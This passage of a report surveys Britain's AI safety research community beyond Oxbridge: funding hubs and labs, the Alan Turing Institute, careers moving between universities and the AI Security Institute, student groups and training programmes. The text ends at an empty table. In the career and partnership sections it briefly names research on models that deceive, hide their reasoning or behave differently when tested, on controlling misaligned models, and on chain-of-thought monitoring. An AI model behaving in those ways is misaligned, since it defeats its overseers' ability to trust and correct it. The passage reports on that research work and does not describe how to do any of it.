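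Six of the nine hubs include Oxford or Cambridge. Cambridge is in five, and Oxford is in two and leads one of them. The other three hubs work on collective intelligence, causality in healthcare and edge computing. EPSRC has helped to build networks outside Oxbridge, but there is no sign that it wanted to build one separate from Oxford and Cambridge, or that it had safety in mind.

### SOFAIR and BOLD

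In June 2026 EPSRC announced two national laboratories that are smaller and more concentrated than the hubs. UCL's David Barber leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. Oxford's Jakob Foerster leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), with UCL and Imperial. EPSRC had planned a single lab for £40 million, but the two will now share up to £60 million. Each lab gets about £8 million initially, and UKRI made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026.

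Safety plays a small part in the plans of both. SOFAIR is looking for alternatives to the few designs on which most AI models now depend, and wants the results to be open source and cheap to run. Barber complains that existing systems give inaccurate answers. Mirella Lapata, who works on language processing at Edinburgh, hopes for systems that are "more reliable, more transparent, and more widely accessible", according to the university. A researcher in trustworthy AI would share these aims, but they have little to do with loss of control.

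BOLD's stated aim is AI that can "operate safely and effectively in the real world" (University of Oxford, *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*, 2026), and Foerster also wants AI to be "better aligned with human needs". But safety is not one of BOLD's three research headings. The lab will look for replacements for backpropagation (the standard method of adjusting a neural network after each error), train AI systems to work with people, and build robots that learn from limited data. Research on how people and AI work together could easily cover safety, and a robot that learns in a real kitchen has to be physically safe.

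BOLD will publish its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Researchers disagree about whether this helps safety. Outsiders can examine an open model much more thoroughly, but nobody can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. The UK Government made a mostly economic case for the labs in its announcement, *UK backs new AI labs*, whose headline promised lower costs along with better reliability and ease of use.

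The membership of the two labs fits the idea of a separate community less well than their aims do. SOFAIR has four member universities and BOLD has three, which gives nine pairs of universities working together within a lab. Only two of these pairs (UCL with Edinburgh, and UCL with Imperial) are between universities outside Oxbridge. Six join one of those universities to Oxford or Cambridge, and the last is Oxford with Cambridge. Both labs include UCL and Oxford, so a UCL researcher in either lab would have Oxford colleagues.

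These links could become strong. Foerster, Antoine Cully of Imperial and Tim Rocktäschel of UCL plan to combine their labs and run BOLD as one organisation. They intend to start with 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students, and each of the national labs has £2 million set aside for doctoral students. If the plan works, a student at Imperial might know BOLD's people in Oxford better than they know most of the academics in the next building. Treating Oxbridge as a separate community would then divide that student's research group.

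EPSRC also funds individuals. In November 2026 UKRI announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows, who share more than £39 million. Seventeen hold "pioneer interdisciplinary" fellowships, which are only for established researchers without a background in core AI research, according to UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships (invite only)*. The other three are global fellowships, so at most three of the 20 places could go to people who already specialised in AI safety or any other branch of AI.

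The projects UKRI describes support this. Thiago Sogo Bezerra at King's will improve measurements of neutrinos, which may help with nuclear reactor safety. Neil Cummins at the London School of Economics will use AI to read more than a million handwritten wills. Others will study underground conditions (Roisin Buckley, Glasgow), protein design (Jonathan Phillips, Exeter) and health data (Michael Inouye, Cambridge). The project closest to AI safety is led by the Oxford physicist Jocelyn Monroe, who will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy systems for spotting extremely rare events. That could be useful to people who worry about rare AI failures, but her subject is particle physics. None of the six is a safety researcher in the narrow sense, and the scheme's rules make it unlikely that many of the other fellows are.

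### The Alan Turing Institute

Britain already had an organisation that was supposed to bring its AI researchers together, the Alan Turing Institute. Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick set it up with EPSRC in 2015 as the national institute for data science. It added AI in 2017, and eight more universities joined, including Leeds, Manchester and Newcastle, according to The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*. A looser association, the Turing University Network, followed and reportedly grew to more than 60 universities. On paper, the institute and its network are the closest Britain has to a single academic AI community, and three of the institute's five founding universities are outside Oxbridge.

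Many academics didn't feel part of the Alan Turing Institute. An independent panel led by Nick Jennings examined it in 2023, and EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) records what the panel heard. The founding agreement had given each board member a veto, which slowed decisions. It also risked giving the founding universities too much weight, although they no longer paid towards the institute's core costs. Some researchers felt "disenfranchised". Several academics complained that the institute competed with them for grants and contracts while offering to collaborate with them, and would-be partners struggled to get involved. The panel made a change of governance a condition of further core funding, and the institute had rewritten its constitution by March 2024.

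The review panel saw strong evidence of good research, and some companies and foreign partners called the institute a "one-stop shop" for reaching British academics. But the panel pointed out that giving a company access to academics whom the institute partly employs is different from helping universities form partnerships that continue without it. A community needs the second kind of help. The panel also found no agreed account of how the institute related to the AI Safety Institute (AISI's name at the time) or to Responsible AI UK, two of the organisations closest to its work on safety and ethics.

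Critics outside the review disagree about what went wrong. Jennings's panel thought too few universities had a say. Chalmers (2025), an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, blames governments for handing science policy to "a collection of universities, research councils, and other vested interests". On that view, a board representing 60 universities would be no better than one representing five. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted the government to dismantle the institute and rebuild it "from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025).

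Ministers also wanted the Alan Turing Institute to turn towards defence. In 2025 staff alleged that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that the institute agreed in August to do more defence work. Three weeks later its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her departure. The institute also planned to replace its many large research projects with fewer initiatives. A second review, in April 2026, concluded that value for money was "not yet satisfactory" and recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* gave the institute until September 2026 to draw up a plan, which would then be independently assessed.

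The institute remains open and still does civilian research. In October 2026 it was advertising a permanent post for a senior scientist in language models, at up to £115,000 a year, and The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* still listed the environment and fundamental AI research alongside defence among its missions. Hiring more permanent scientists may well improve the institute's own research, but it will not necessarily help it bring together researchers from elsewhere. If it concentrates on security, it may also become more useful to AISI while having less to offer a sociologist in Leeds or a roboticist in Bristol. For most of the researchers in question, the Turing now looks less likely to become an institutional home than it did in 2023.

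### The comparison with Oxford and Cambridge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Both studied catastrophic risks, of which AI was a large part. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wide readership to the idea of losing control of AI, and in 2018 researchers from both centres worked with several other organisations on a widely read report about the malicious use of AI. No organisation in the table had a comparable early influence on AI safety in the narrow sense.

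The Oxford institute was not permanent either, and closed in April 2024 after 19 years. By the institute's own account, the university's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. Despite its famous founder and wealthy donors, the institute depended on fixed-term contracts and the goodwill of its host, as the centre at King's and Imperial depended on a training grant. Oxford and Cambridge benefited more from an early start and a clear subject than from secure employment.

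Oxford has other places for such work. The university lists an Institute for Ethics in AI and a Laboratory for AI Safety Research among its strengths, though the second is probably the government-backed Laboratory for AI Security Research. When an Oxford centre closes, some of its people can move to another nearby. A doctoral graduate of the King's and Imperial centre who wants to stay in narrow-sense safety has fewer obvious places to go at either university, although Imperial's new lab may become one.

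### What an organisation chart can show

Lists of centres are good evidence of who has agreed to work with whom, for how long and on what subject, but not of how many separate groups exist. Barber directs both the Gen AI Hub and SOFAIR (Gen AI Hub, *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*), and all four of SOFAIR's universities also belong to the hub. A chart of both organisations may therefore count some links between the same people twice.

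A chart also shows little about how well the people inside one box know each other. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence at King's exists partly to introduce the university's academics to one another. By July 2024 it had 105 affiliates from eight of the university's nine faculties, and 88% of them had attended or contributed to at least one of its events that year. Its director still described "fragmentation across disciplines" as something King's had to overcome. One affiliate, Mercedes Bunz, who had raised the Ofqual algorithm after the Bletchley summit, held grants for research on AI art and on AI in city streets, and credited the affiliate scheme with helping to inform her grant writing. Bunz and a King's expert in verification both belong to the institute and may have met at one of its events, but that doesn't mean either uses the other's work.

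It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook a community because it has no formal centre. Two lecturers at Bristol and York could read each other's drafts every week and send each other their best students without appearing on any chart of research centres, and a community could consist largely of friendships like theirs.

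## Staff moves between universities, the AI Security Institute and London labs

Informal ties often begin when two people work together and one of them then changes jobs. A researcher who leaves UCL for AISI can still suggest a joint paper to former colleagues or send them a student. If enough people move between enough institutions, separate departments could grow into a community without anybody founding a centre. But the same moves could leave those departments with too few people to train anyone.

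### Routes in and out of a university

A university can lend someone to another employer for a fixed period, called a secondment, or share them through a joint appointment. Doctoral graduates can join the AI Security Institute, a lab or a non-profit straight away or after a few years of research elsewhere. People who have worked outside academia can return to a university or join one later in their careers.

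The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers secondments and consulting contracts as well as ordinary jobs, and pays for some of its staff's collaborations with outside researchers, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Its ordinary terms make a joint appointment difficult, though. AISI's 2026 advert *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* asks for at least nine working days a fortnight, which would leave a lecturer one day, perhaps enough to keep supervising a doctoral student but not to teach a normal course.

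AISI is more flexible with junior people. Its Human Influence team, which studies how AI systems persuade and deceive their users, has advertised six-month posts, full-time or part-time. AISI considers them particularly suitable for recent master's graduates and early-stage doctoral students. A doctoral student from Leeds could take one, then return with new contacts to finish the doctorate.

### How AISI recruits

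The civil service normally has to fill jobs by fair and open competition, though the law allows exceptions for urgent needs and scarce skills. In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, for help because the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Commission piloted "Class Approvals" with AISI, which let AISI hire a small number of people within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. The Commission later expanded the pilot and offered the same approach to other organisations. A university can take months to appoint a lecturer, so when both want the same person, AISI will often hire them first.

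Most technical offers at AISI are between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, almost half is a "technical allowance" added to an ordinary civil service salary, and AISI's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to that salary. The Star reports that many staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to work there, and some call the job a "tour of duty".

Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of AISI's founding members, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years advising on technology policy, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). AISI has since advertised for someone to work on pay and retention, which its advert, *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, describes as top priorities for the institute's director and chief technical officer.

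AISI does, however, pay well compared with universities. Its lowest technical band starts at £65,000, well above what British universities usually pay someone who has just finished a doctorate. On pay alone, AISI is therefore a more serious competitor to the universities than to the labs, since the same offer can be a pay cut for an engineer at OpenAI and a large rise for a postdoctoral researcher at Edinburgh.

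Security vetting also gives AISI a reason to recruit people who already live in Britain. The biological models job requires Developed Vetting, a high level of clearance that typically requires around ten years of UK residence. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work, and not every job involves vetting. But GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* points out that the clearance process can stop experts without a long history in the UK from sharing what they know in classified settings. A long-term British resident with a doctorate from Southampton would get through vetting more easily than a leading researcher who had just arrived from Berkeley.

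In its advertising, by contrast, AISI names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford as the origins of its senior staff, which match the backgrounds of three of its best-known leaders. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Yarin Gal, a former research director, is a professor at Oxford. Adam Beaumont, who was interim director in May 2026, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Xander Davies, who leads a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), came from Harvard.

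None of these five went to AISI directly from a British university outside Oxbridge, but five prominent people are a poor guide to a technical staff of more than 100. In some job adverts, AISI refers more vaguely to alumni of "top universities", which could include UCL or Edinburgh.

### Nine careers

The careers of less senior researchers show more clearly how these universities are connected to AISI. Seven of the nine people in the table have studied or worked at a British university outside Oxbridge. The other two, Irving and Leung, are included for comparison.

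| Person | Career | Known dates | Direction, for universities outside Oxbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Kirk | UCL doctorate, then AISI | Doctorate finished January 2025 | Out |
| Asa Cooper Stickland | Edinburgh doctorate, New York University, then AISI | Not stated | Out |
| Francis Rhys Ward | Cardiff, then Imperial doctorate; has worked at AISI and five other organisations; now at Arrow, a London non-profit | Began work on AI risk in 2019 | Out |
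| Alex Spies | Imperial doctorate, then FAR.AI, a non-profit | Not stated | Out |
| Tim Rocktäschel | UCL doctorate, Oxford, Meta, then UCL and Google DeepMind together | Not stated | Out and back |
| Joar Skalse | Oxford doctorate, own start-up, then King's | Doctorate 2025; start-up 2025–26 | In |
| Edward Stevinson | Oxford and Edinburgh degrees, industry, then Imperial doctorate | Not stated | In |
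| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, AISI, then a new non-profit | Started at AISI April 2024 | Neither |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, then AISI; also adviser to the prime minister | Became adviser August 2025 | Neither |

Kirk studied in UCL's DARK Lab. As a student, he named his supervisors as Rocktäschel, who leads the lab, and Edward Grefenstette. He is now acting lead of an AISI sub-team that looks for tendencies in AI models which could lead to a loss of control, according to MATS, a training programme where he is a mentor. Cooper Stickland does similar work, testing methods for controlling misaligned models and building "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland* lists Iain Murray of Edinburgh as his doctoral supervisor.

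Spies tries to reduce deceptive behaviour in advanced models. His doctorate was about making the internal workings of neural networks understandable. FAR.AI's staff profile, *Alex Spies*, lists two advisers at Imperial, Murray Shanahan and Alessandra Russo, who now directs Imperial's lab with Thomson Reuters. Ward wrote his Imperial doctorate on deception by AI systems.

All four people who left now work on AI safety in the narrow sense. The Systemic AI Safety Grants paid for little narrow-sense work at these universities, but UCL, Edinburgh and Imperial have trained people who do such work elsewhere. Of the four doctorates, Ward's was the most clearly about a narrow-sense problem. Kirk's was on how language models and other AI agents generalise from their training, which is useful for safety and for much else.

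Ward is the best single example of someone whose career links British universities. He took his first degree at Cardiff and trained in the doctoral centre that King's and Imperial shared. As a student, he considered the centre's "strong community" of students and supervisors its main benefit, according to the Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *Francis Rhys Ward*. He has also worked at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. But MATS's *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)* also lists Redwood Research in California and LawZero in Canada among his employers, so his career is about as good evidence for an international field as for a British one.

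Three of the nine moved into a university. Rocktäschel returned to UCL, where he had done his doctorate, and is a professor there. Skalse, a member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute during his doctorate, ran a start-up for about a year and is now a postdoctoral researcher in "technical AI safety" at King's, according to King's College London's *Joar Skalse*. Stevinson worked at IBM and two smaller companies before starting a doctorate at Imperial on how neural networks represent information and how attackers can exploit this. Imperial College London's *Edward Stevinson* also links him to the university's work on safe AI.

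All three had been at Oxford. King's, Imperial and UCL can evidently attract people from there, but this weakens the claim that the three departments belong to a community distinct from Oxford.

None of the three came from AISI. Gal comes closest in this group to being an academic who has spent time at AISI and holds a university post, but his post is at Oxford. Someone leaving AISI to become a lecturer at Bristol or York would be much better evidence of a community outside Oxbridge.

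Some people join a second organisation before they graduate. One current doctoral student at UCL came to London after a degree at Stanford and a year at a robotics start-up in Singapore. The student also works with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit where Ward has worked too. Small organisations like this may connect UCL with Imperial at least as well as AISI does, but these links would not appear in grant records.

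### Counting the moves

The nine careers show which routes exist, but not how often people take them. The sample is also biased, because people with MATS profiles have usually become mentors, and mentors often work at AISI or a non-profit. A graduate who became a lecturer at Southampton would be less likely to have a profile. The four moves out and two moves in are therefore weak evidence of the overall direction of movement.

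Zeki Data, a British company, has made the kind of count this section needs, but for the AI industry. Using public information compiled in August 2026, it tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind was hiring about 12 such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic hired 22 for each departure in 2025.

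Zeki also found that, of those who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. The remaining 40% covers every other destination, including start-ups, retirement and universities. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said an unusually large number of the more research-minded staff had left to start companies, often taking friends with them.

These numbers don't include AISI or the universities as employers, and most of the 20,900 people probably don't work on safety. Still, 2026 seems a relatively good time for a British university to hire from Google DeepMind. The lab made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki recorded across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Some of its researchers dislike its shift from open-ended science to commercial products. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the lab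 had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months. A university can offer more freedom to publish, though it can't match the pay.

A similar count for British safety research could list everyone who has finished a doctorate on a safety-related subject at the seven universities since 2019, and record where each of them worked in every year afterwards. That might come to a few hundred people rather than 20,900, and many of them have public profiles. The hard part would be deciding which doctorates to include.

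### Circulation or drain

One argument that these moves build a community is that Kirk, who trained at UCL, and Cooper Stickland, who trained at Edinburgh, now work on closely related problems at AISI. If each still talks to his old supervisor, an idea can get from Murray's group in Edinburgh to Rocktäschel's in London through two people who probably see each other most weeks. Ward's time at AISI adds a link to Imperial. AISI's Model Transparency team, which studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently during tests, also tells applicants that they may work with FAR.AI, where Spies went after Imperial. On this view, by employing people from different universities, AISI does some of what the Alan Turing Institute was supposed to do.

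Joint appointments also help students and universities. Rocktäschel, who is a professor at UCL and a team leader at Google DeepMind, can introduce students to people and problems they would be unlikely to meet in a university department. The arrangement also lets UCL keep a senior researcher it might otherwise have lost entirely.

Staff moves may also become a more important link if AISI gives fewer grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They think AISI should concentrate on work only it can do, and give "becoming a research funder" as an example of what to avoid.

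However, AISI has the same kind of staff links with Harvard, New York University and Oxford. If staff movement through AISI makes UCL and Edinburgh part of one community, it is hard to see why that community would exclude these three universities.

The opposing argument is that the universities are losing the people who would have trained their next students. Suppose a lecturer takes on one new doctoral student a year. After ten years, that lecturer has started ten researchers on their careers, and some of them will be supervising students of their own. If the same person goes to AISI instead, AISI gains a good scientist, but the university loses those ten researchers and the students they would have supervised. Because AISI pays junior researchers more than universities do, the people who leave will often be the best candidates for lectureships.

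Demand for these people will probably grow. The government's budget package in October 2026 included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab as well as the extra £120 million for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The lab may well want the same computational biologists AISI has been trying to hire, many of whom now work in university departments.

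One weakness of this argument is that universities have few permanent posts to offer. In most sciences the majority of doctoral graduates eventually leave academia, and UCL lost a future lecturer when Kirk left only if it would have had a job for him. None of the four people who left is known to have held a lectureship first. Their careers are evidence that universities don't keep all their graduates, which is a milder problem than losing supervisors. Without AISI, some of them might have joined a frontier lab or taken a job unrelated to safety.

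The people who left have continued to teach. Kirk and Cooper Stickland have mentored trainees at MATS, Cooper Stickland has also mentored for two other programmes, and Spies has led projects at AI Safety Camp. Their trainees get expert supervision, but this work doesn't provide universities outside Oxbridge with supervisors. Moves in the other direction have not made up for this so far. Skalse has the kind of post that is usually temporary and rarely allows someone to be a student's main supervisor, and Stevinson is a student himself.

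On these cases, then, the drain of existing supervisors looks unproven, and circulation looks real but not especially British. Better evidence would come from following people for several years after they move:

- **Joint papers.** If Kirk keeps publishing with people at UCL on projects that began after he left, the tie is alive. Papers that came out in his first year at AISI would say little, because he may have done the work as a student.
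- **Students.** Academics with joint appointments should still be taking on new doctoral students at about the usual rate, and meeting them often. A professor whose name stays on a university's website while someone else does the supervising is closer to a loss.
- **Posts.** When a safety researcher leaves, the university may hire another one, hire a specialist in something else, or leave the job empty. Only the first of these keeps the subject going there.
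- **Returns.** AISI has existed for three years, so people who joined for a two-year tour have only recently begun to leave. Where they go next will be informative.

The two early examples of senior people looking beyond AISI both involve California. Leung has a part-time fellowship there, and Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he is returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He plans to start a non-profit for alignment research there and will continue to advise AISI. Neither he nor Leung came from a British university outside Oxbridge, so their choices are weak evidence of what Kirk or Cooper Stickland will do.

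The AI Security Institute (AISI) is recruiting a chief research officer to lead it alongside the director. The job advert, *Chief Research Officer*, requires a substantial record of original research on frontier AI and credibility with leading researchers, labs and governments. A professor from Imperial or Edinburgh could qualify and would bring many academic contacts, but the appointment would take a supervisor away from one of the few universities that have several.

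### The research agreement with Google DeepMind

People can also work together without changing employer. In December 2025, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a research agreement that went beyond their existing work on testing models. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind will share models, data and ideas that it doesn't make public with AISI, and the two will publish joint papers. A wider agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, gives AISI priority access to the company's most advanced models.

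Isaac and Larter list three subjects for the joint research. The first is how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The second is how AI might affect the economy, which the partners will study by simulating real work tasks. The third is "socioaffective misalignment", where a model follows its instructions correctly but still harms a person's wellbeing, for example by encouraging an unhealthy attachment. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* includes only the first two among its initial subjects. The omission may not mean much, since AISI's Human Influence team already studies relationships between people and AI.

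Neither announcement gives universities a role or provides for staff exchanges. The agreement strengthens AISI's link with a London lab but affects universities only indirectly. It probably makes AISI more attractive to academics, because a researcher who moves there from York could get access to models and data that York can't provide. A university could still join some of the work through a former student at AISI or a professor with a second job at Google DeepMind, which would favour UCL over universities with fewer such contacts.

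Academics who stay in universities may be missing less than this suggests. Irving used to think that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, but after two years at AISI he considers that a mistake. Some work needs a company's resources, such as full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the most advanced models. But he now thinks there is far more room for independent research than he had realised, and that company safety teams tend to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies.

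## Student groups and training programmes

Universities that lose researchers to AISI and the labs will need students to replace them, and many students first hear about AI safety from a student-run group. At least seven universities outside Oxford and Cambridge have had such a group in recent years: Bristol, Cardiff, Durham, Edinburgh, Imperial, King's and Nottingham. Several of these groups teach much the same material as groups in Brazil or Taiwan, and non-profits run most of the paid programmes that members can apply to afterwards.

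### A term in a student group

A new member usually begins with an introductory course, which many groups call a fellowship although it is unpaid. For early 2025, for example, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative planned cohorts of five to eight people, who would meet a facilitator for two hours a week over six weeks and do all the reading during the sessions. They would spend three weeks on the basics and three on either a technical or a governance track.

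Groups elsewhere divide the subject in the same way. At Nottingham, NAISI has a technical fellowship and a governance one, each with its own student organiser. Bristol's BAISC has core, technical and policy reading groups. According to BAISC's *Technical Reading Group*, members of the technical group mainly read new research and do lab sessions, for which they need some maths and computer science.

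The Durham AI Safety Initiative (unrelated to the government institute with the same initials) assumes no technical background in its introductory seminars. Durham AISI's *Our Programs* lists three recent topics: tests of what AI models can do, AI's role in US-China relations, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. In the more advanced reading group, anyone can suggest a paper and present it briefly before the discussion. The organisers also run pizza evenings and pub quizzes, and call building community their "most important goal".

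Most groups invite speakers too. AI Safety Hub Edinburgh, which holds a discussion every Tuesday evening, lists 19 talks since October 2022. The speakers include Yoshua Bengio from Montréal, Dan Hendrycks from California and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Thirteen talks were in 2023, one was in 2024, and four were within a month of each other in autumn 2025. The list may be incomplete, but such gaps are common in student societies because a few organisers do most of the work and then graduate.

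The student-run group Imperial Mechanistic Interpretability does its own research, with projects on image-generating diffusion models and on the parts of a language model that make it refuse a request. Other groups mostly help members find research elsewhere. Cardiff's students' union society, AI Safety Cardiff University, offers talks and an introductory fellowship, and tells members about internships, paid fellowships and careers. Durham's organisers help people apply to competitive research programmes such as MATS.

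None of the seven seems to publish its membership, and few mention academic staff. Durham has the clearest link to staff. Durham AISI's *About Us* names four student organisers and two doctoral researchers, one in interpretability and one in law. The group also tries to recruit lecturers, offering to tell them where they could find money for safety research and to introduce them to people in the field. Durham AISI's *AI Safety Project Support* suggests open problems to students choosing a project. A lecturer who agrees to supervise a dissertation on one of these may learn the subject along with the student, so the university could gain a safety researcher at little expense.

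The Kings AI Reading Group connects King's and Imperial, which ran a doctoral centre together. Its organiser has email addresses at both universities, and the group met online in 2025, so people at either could easily attend. It covers safety and security along with more general subjects such as reinforcement learning. Its most recent announcement was of a summer break in August 2025.

King's and UCL also have general AI societies, but neither is dedicated to safety. King's AI Society runs workshops, prompt-writing competitions and consulting projects with start-ups, and Students' Union UCL's *The Home of Artificial Intelligence at UCL* advertises hackathons and careers events.

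### Counting the groups

AISafety.com, a website that helps people enter the field, keeps a worldwide directory called *In-person AI safety communities*. The copy dated 30 March 2026 lists four active groups at British universities: Oxford, Cambridge, Durham and Edinburgh. An undated and probably older copy also lists a new group at Bristol and a general AI society at Warwick.

The March count of two groups inside Oxbridge and two outside is misleading because it misses five of the seven groups described above. Bryce Robertson, who helps to maintain the site, has written that lists of local groups tend to go out of date and that the upkeep was "largely ad hoc" until recently. The directory also relies partly on people reporting groups, so it is more likely to include those whose organisers already use the field's online forums. It could easily miss a society that recruits through WhatsApp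 or Instagram, as Nottingham's and Bristol's do. There may be more groups, so seven is a minimum.

The directory is still of some use for comparing countries, provided its gaps are about as bad everywhere. It lists active groups at more than 30 American universities and at least six Dutch ones, along with a national network for the Netherlands and a national initiative for Germany. For Britain, it lists groups at individual universities, London meetups and shared offices, but no national network. A strong student community across Britain would probably have set one up by now, since it takes little more than a mailing list and an annual meeting.

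The Bristol and Nottingham groups seem to have some connection. Their websites have almost identical section headings and credit their course materials in nearly the same words. One group may have copied the other, or both may have used a template from elsewhere. A shared template is only a weak link, but there are few other visible links between student groups outside London.

In 2022 an organiser who was encouraging students to start groups knew of only 16 worldwide with substantial safety activities, and of about 30 by that November. Five of the original 16, nearly a third, were British: Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial, Warwick and the London School of Economics (LSE). Most belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and ran safety courses alongside other activities. Robertson later counted more than 100 in-person communities,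 but these include city meetups and offices, so the two totals aren't comparable. Britain's share of university groups is now much smaller than in 2022, even after adding the five that the directory misses, because the subject has spread faster in other countries.

### Money and teaching materials

Open Philanthropy, an American organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the main funder of these groups for several years. Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact* (2023) records a grant of £318,410 to the London non-profit of that name for effective altruism and AI safety groups at Imperial, King's, LSE and UCL, and for a shared office in London. The non-profit mentored the student organisers, ran retreats and encouraged the four universities' groups to work together.

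Arcadia Impact took on this work partly because London's student groups had been short of reliable organisers. In roughly its first year, more than 200 people applied to the reading groups, at four universities with a combined 114,000 students. Arcadia's work is the best example of anyone deliberately building ties between student groups outside Oxbridge, and it is evidence for a community in London at least. But Safe AI London, Arcadia's project for people who wanted careers in AI safety, was inactive by March 2026.

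In July 2025, Open Philanthropy handed its support for student groups to Kairos, a non-profit that already mentored organisers. Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship now provides money and mentoring. A group that isn't a legal entity receives a payment card with a spending limit, so its organiser doesn't have to take the money into a personal bank account. Effective altruism groups must apply elsewhere, so a student who wants Kairos's money has a reason to set up a society specifically for AI safety or AI policy.

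Kairos had only three people in January 2026, but it says the autumn 2025 round of its Pathfinder Fellowship had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. It is unclear how many were British. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* quotes organisers from Oxford, Turin, Chicago and Rio de Janeiro, and the autumn 2026 form invited student organisers "around the world" to apply.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, looks for students who might start new groups. Its organisers found groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities, and all the universities on their priority list are American. They accept suggestions from other countries and expect to expand, but for now a student in Leeds or Belfast depends on an initiative that prioritises universities like Duke and Vanderbilt.

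The teaching materials are international too. Bristol and Nottingham base their technical sessions on courses from BlueDot Impact and ARENA. BlueDot runs introductory courses on alignment and governance. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp that teaches the machine-learning engineering needed for safety research, according to Fox. Edinburgh's fellowship follows BlueDot's curriculum, as do programmes in Utrecht and Rio de Janeiro, and a group in Taipei runs workshops based on ARENA. Organisers can also get a ready-made course from AI Safety Collab, which supplies templates, trains facilitators and arranges calls between local groups.

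These arrangements make the British groups look like local chapters of an international movement, though it has no head office or membership rules. BlueDot and ARENA both have a base in London, so the movement is less American than its funding suggests, and a student in Taipei may be learning from materials made in Britain. But neither organisation is a university or writes specifically for British students.

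The shared curriculum also creates a mismatch between what students learn and what academics at their universities research. BlueDot's alignment course and Cardiff's talks on why powerful AI might be hard to control are about safety in the narrow sense, but few of the Systemic AI Safety Grants to academics were for work of that kind. A Nottingham student who had finished the technical fellowship might find Carl Macrae's work on AI incidents interesting, but would probably have to look elsewhere for an alignment supervisor.

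### Training programmes after the student group

London has an unusual number of programmes for people who have finished an introductory course. Many of them use the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office and research centre that opened in September 2023. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* (Fox, Brozowski and colleagues) lists ARENA, BlueDot and Apollo Research among the centre's occupants. LISA also hosts the extension phase of MATS, in which some trainees continue their projects after the main programme.

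The founders chose London for the offices of the big AI labs, the government's interest in safety, good transport, and skilled people who couldn't or didn't want to move to California. Easier immigration rules than in the United States helped attract MATS and similar programmes. Universities get only a passing mention. Fox and colleagues argue that academia has traditionally led fundamental research for the public good, but that AI is advancing too fast for existing institutions to cover all the safety work, so new kinds of organisation should complement them.

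LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) produces the most academic work of the programmes at LISA. In the first week, participants learn to judge which research projects are worth doing and choose the ones they would like to join. Teams of three or four then spend 12 weeks writing a paper with an experienced supervisor. According to LASR Labs, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 cohort.

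The table compares LASR with four other programmes. Arcadia Impact runs Impact Research Groups for university students, who only have to attend the opening weekend in person. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* describes a full-time fellowship at LISA with mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. The University of Birmingham's *AI Safety research experience and scholarship* is for taught students.

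| Programme | Length | Money | Main activity | Role of universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
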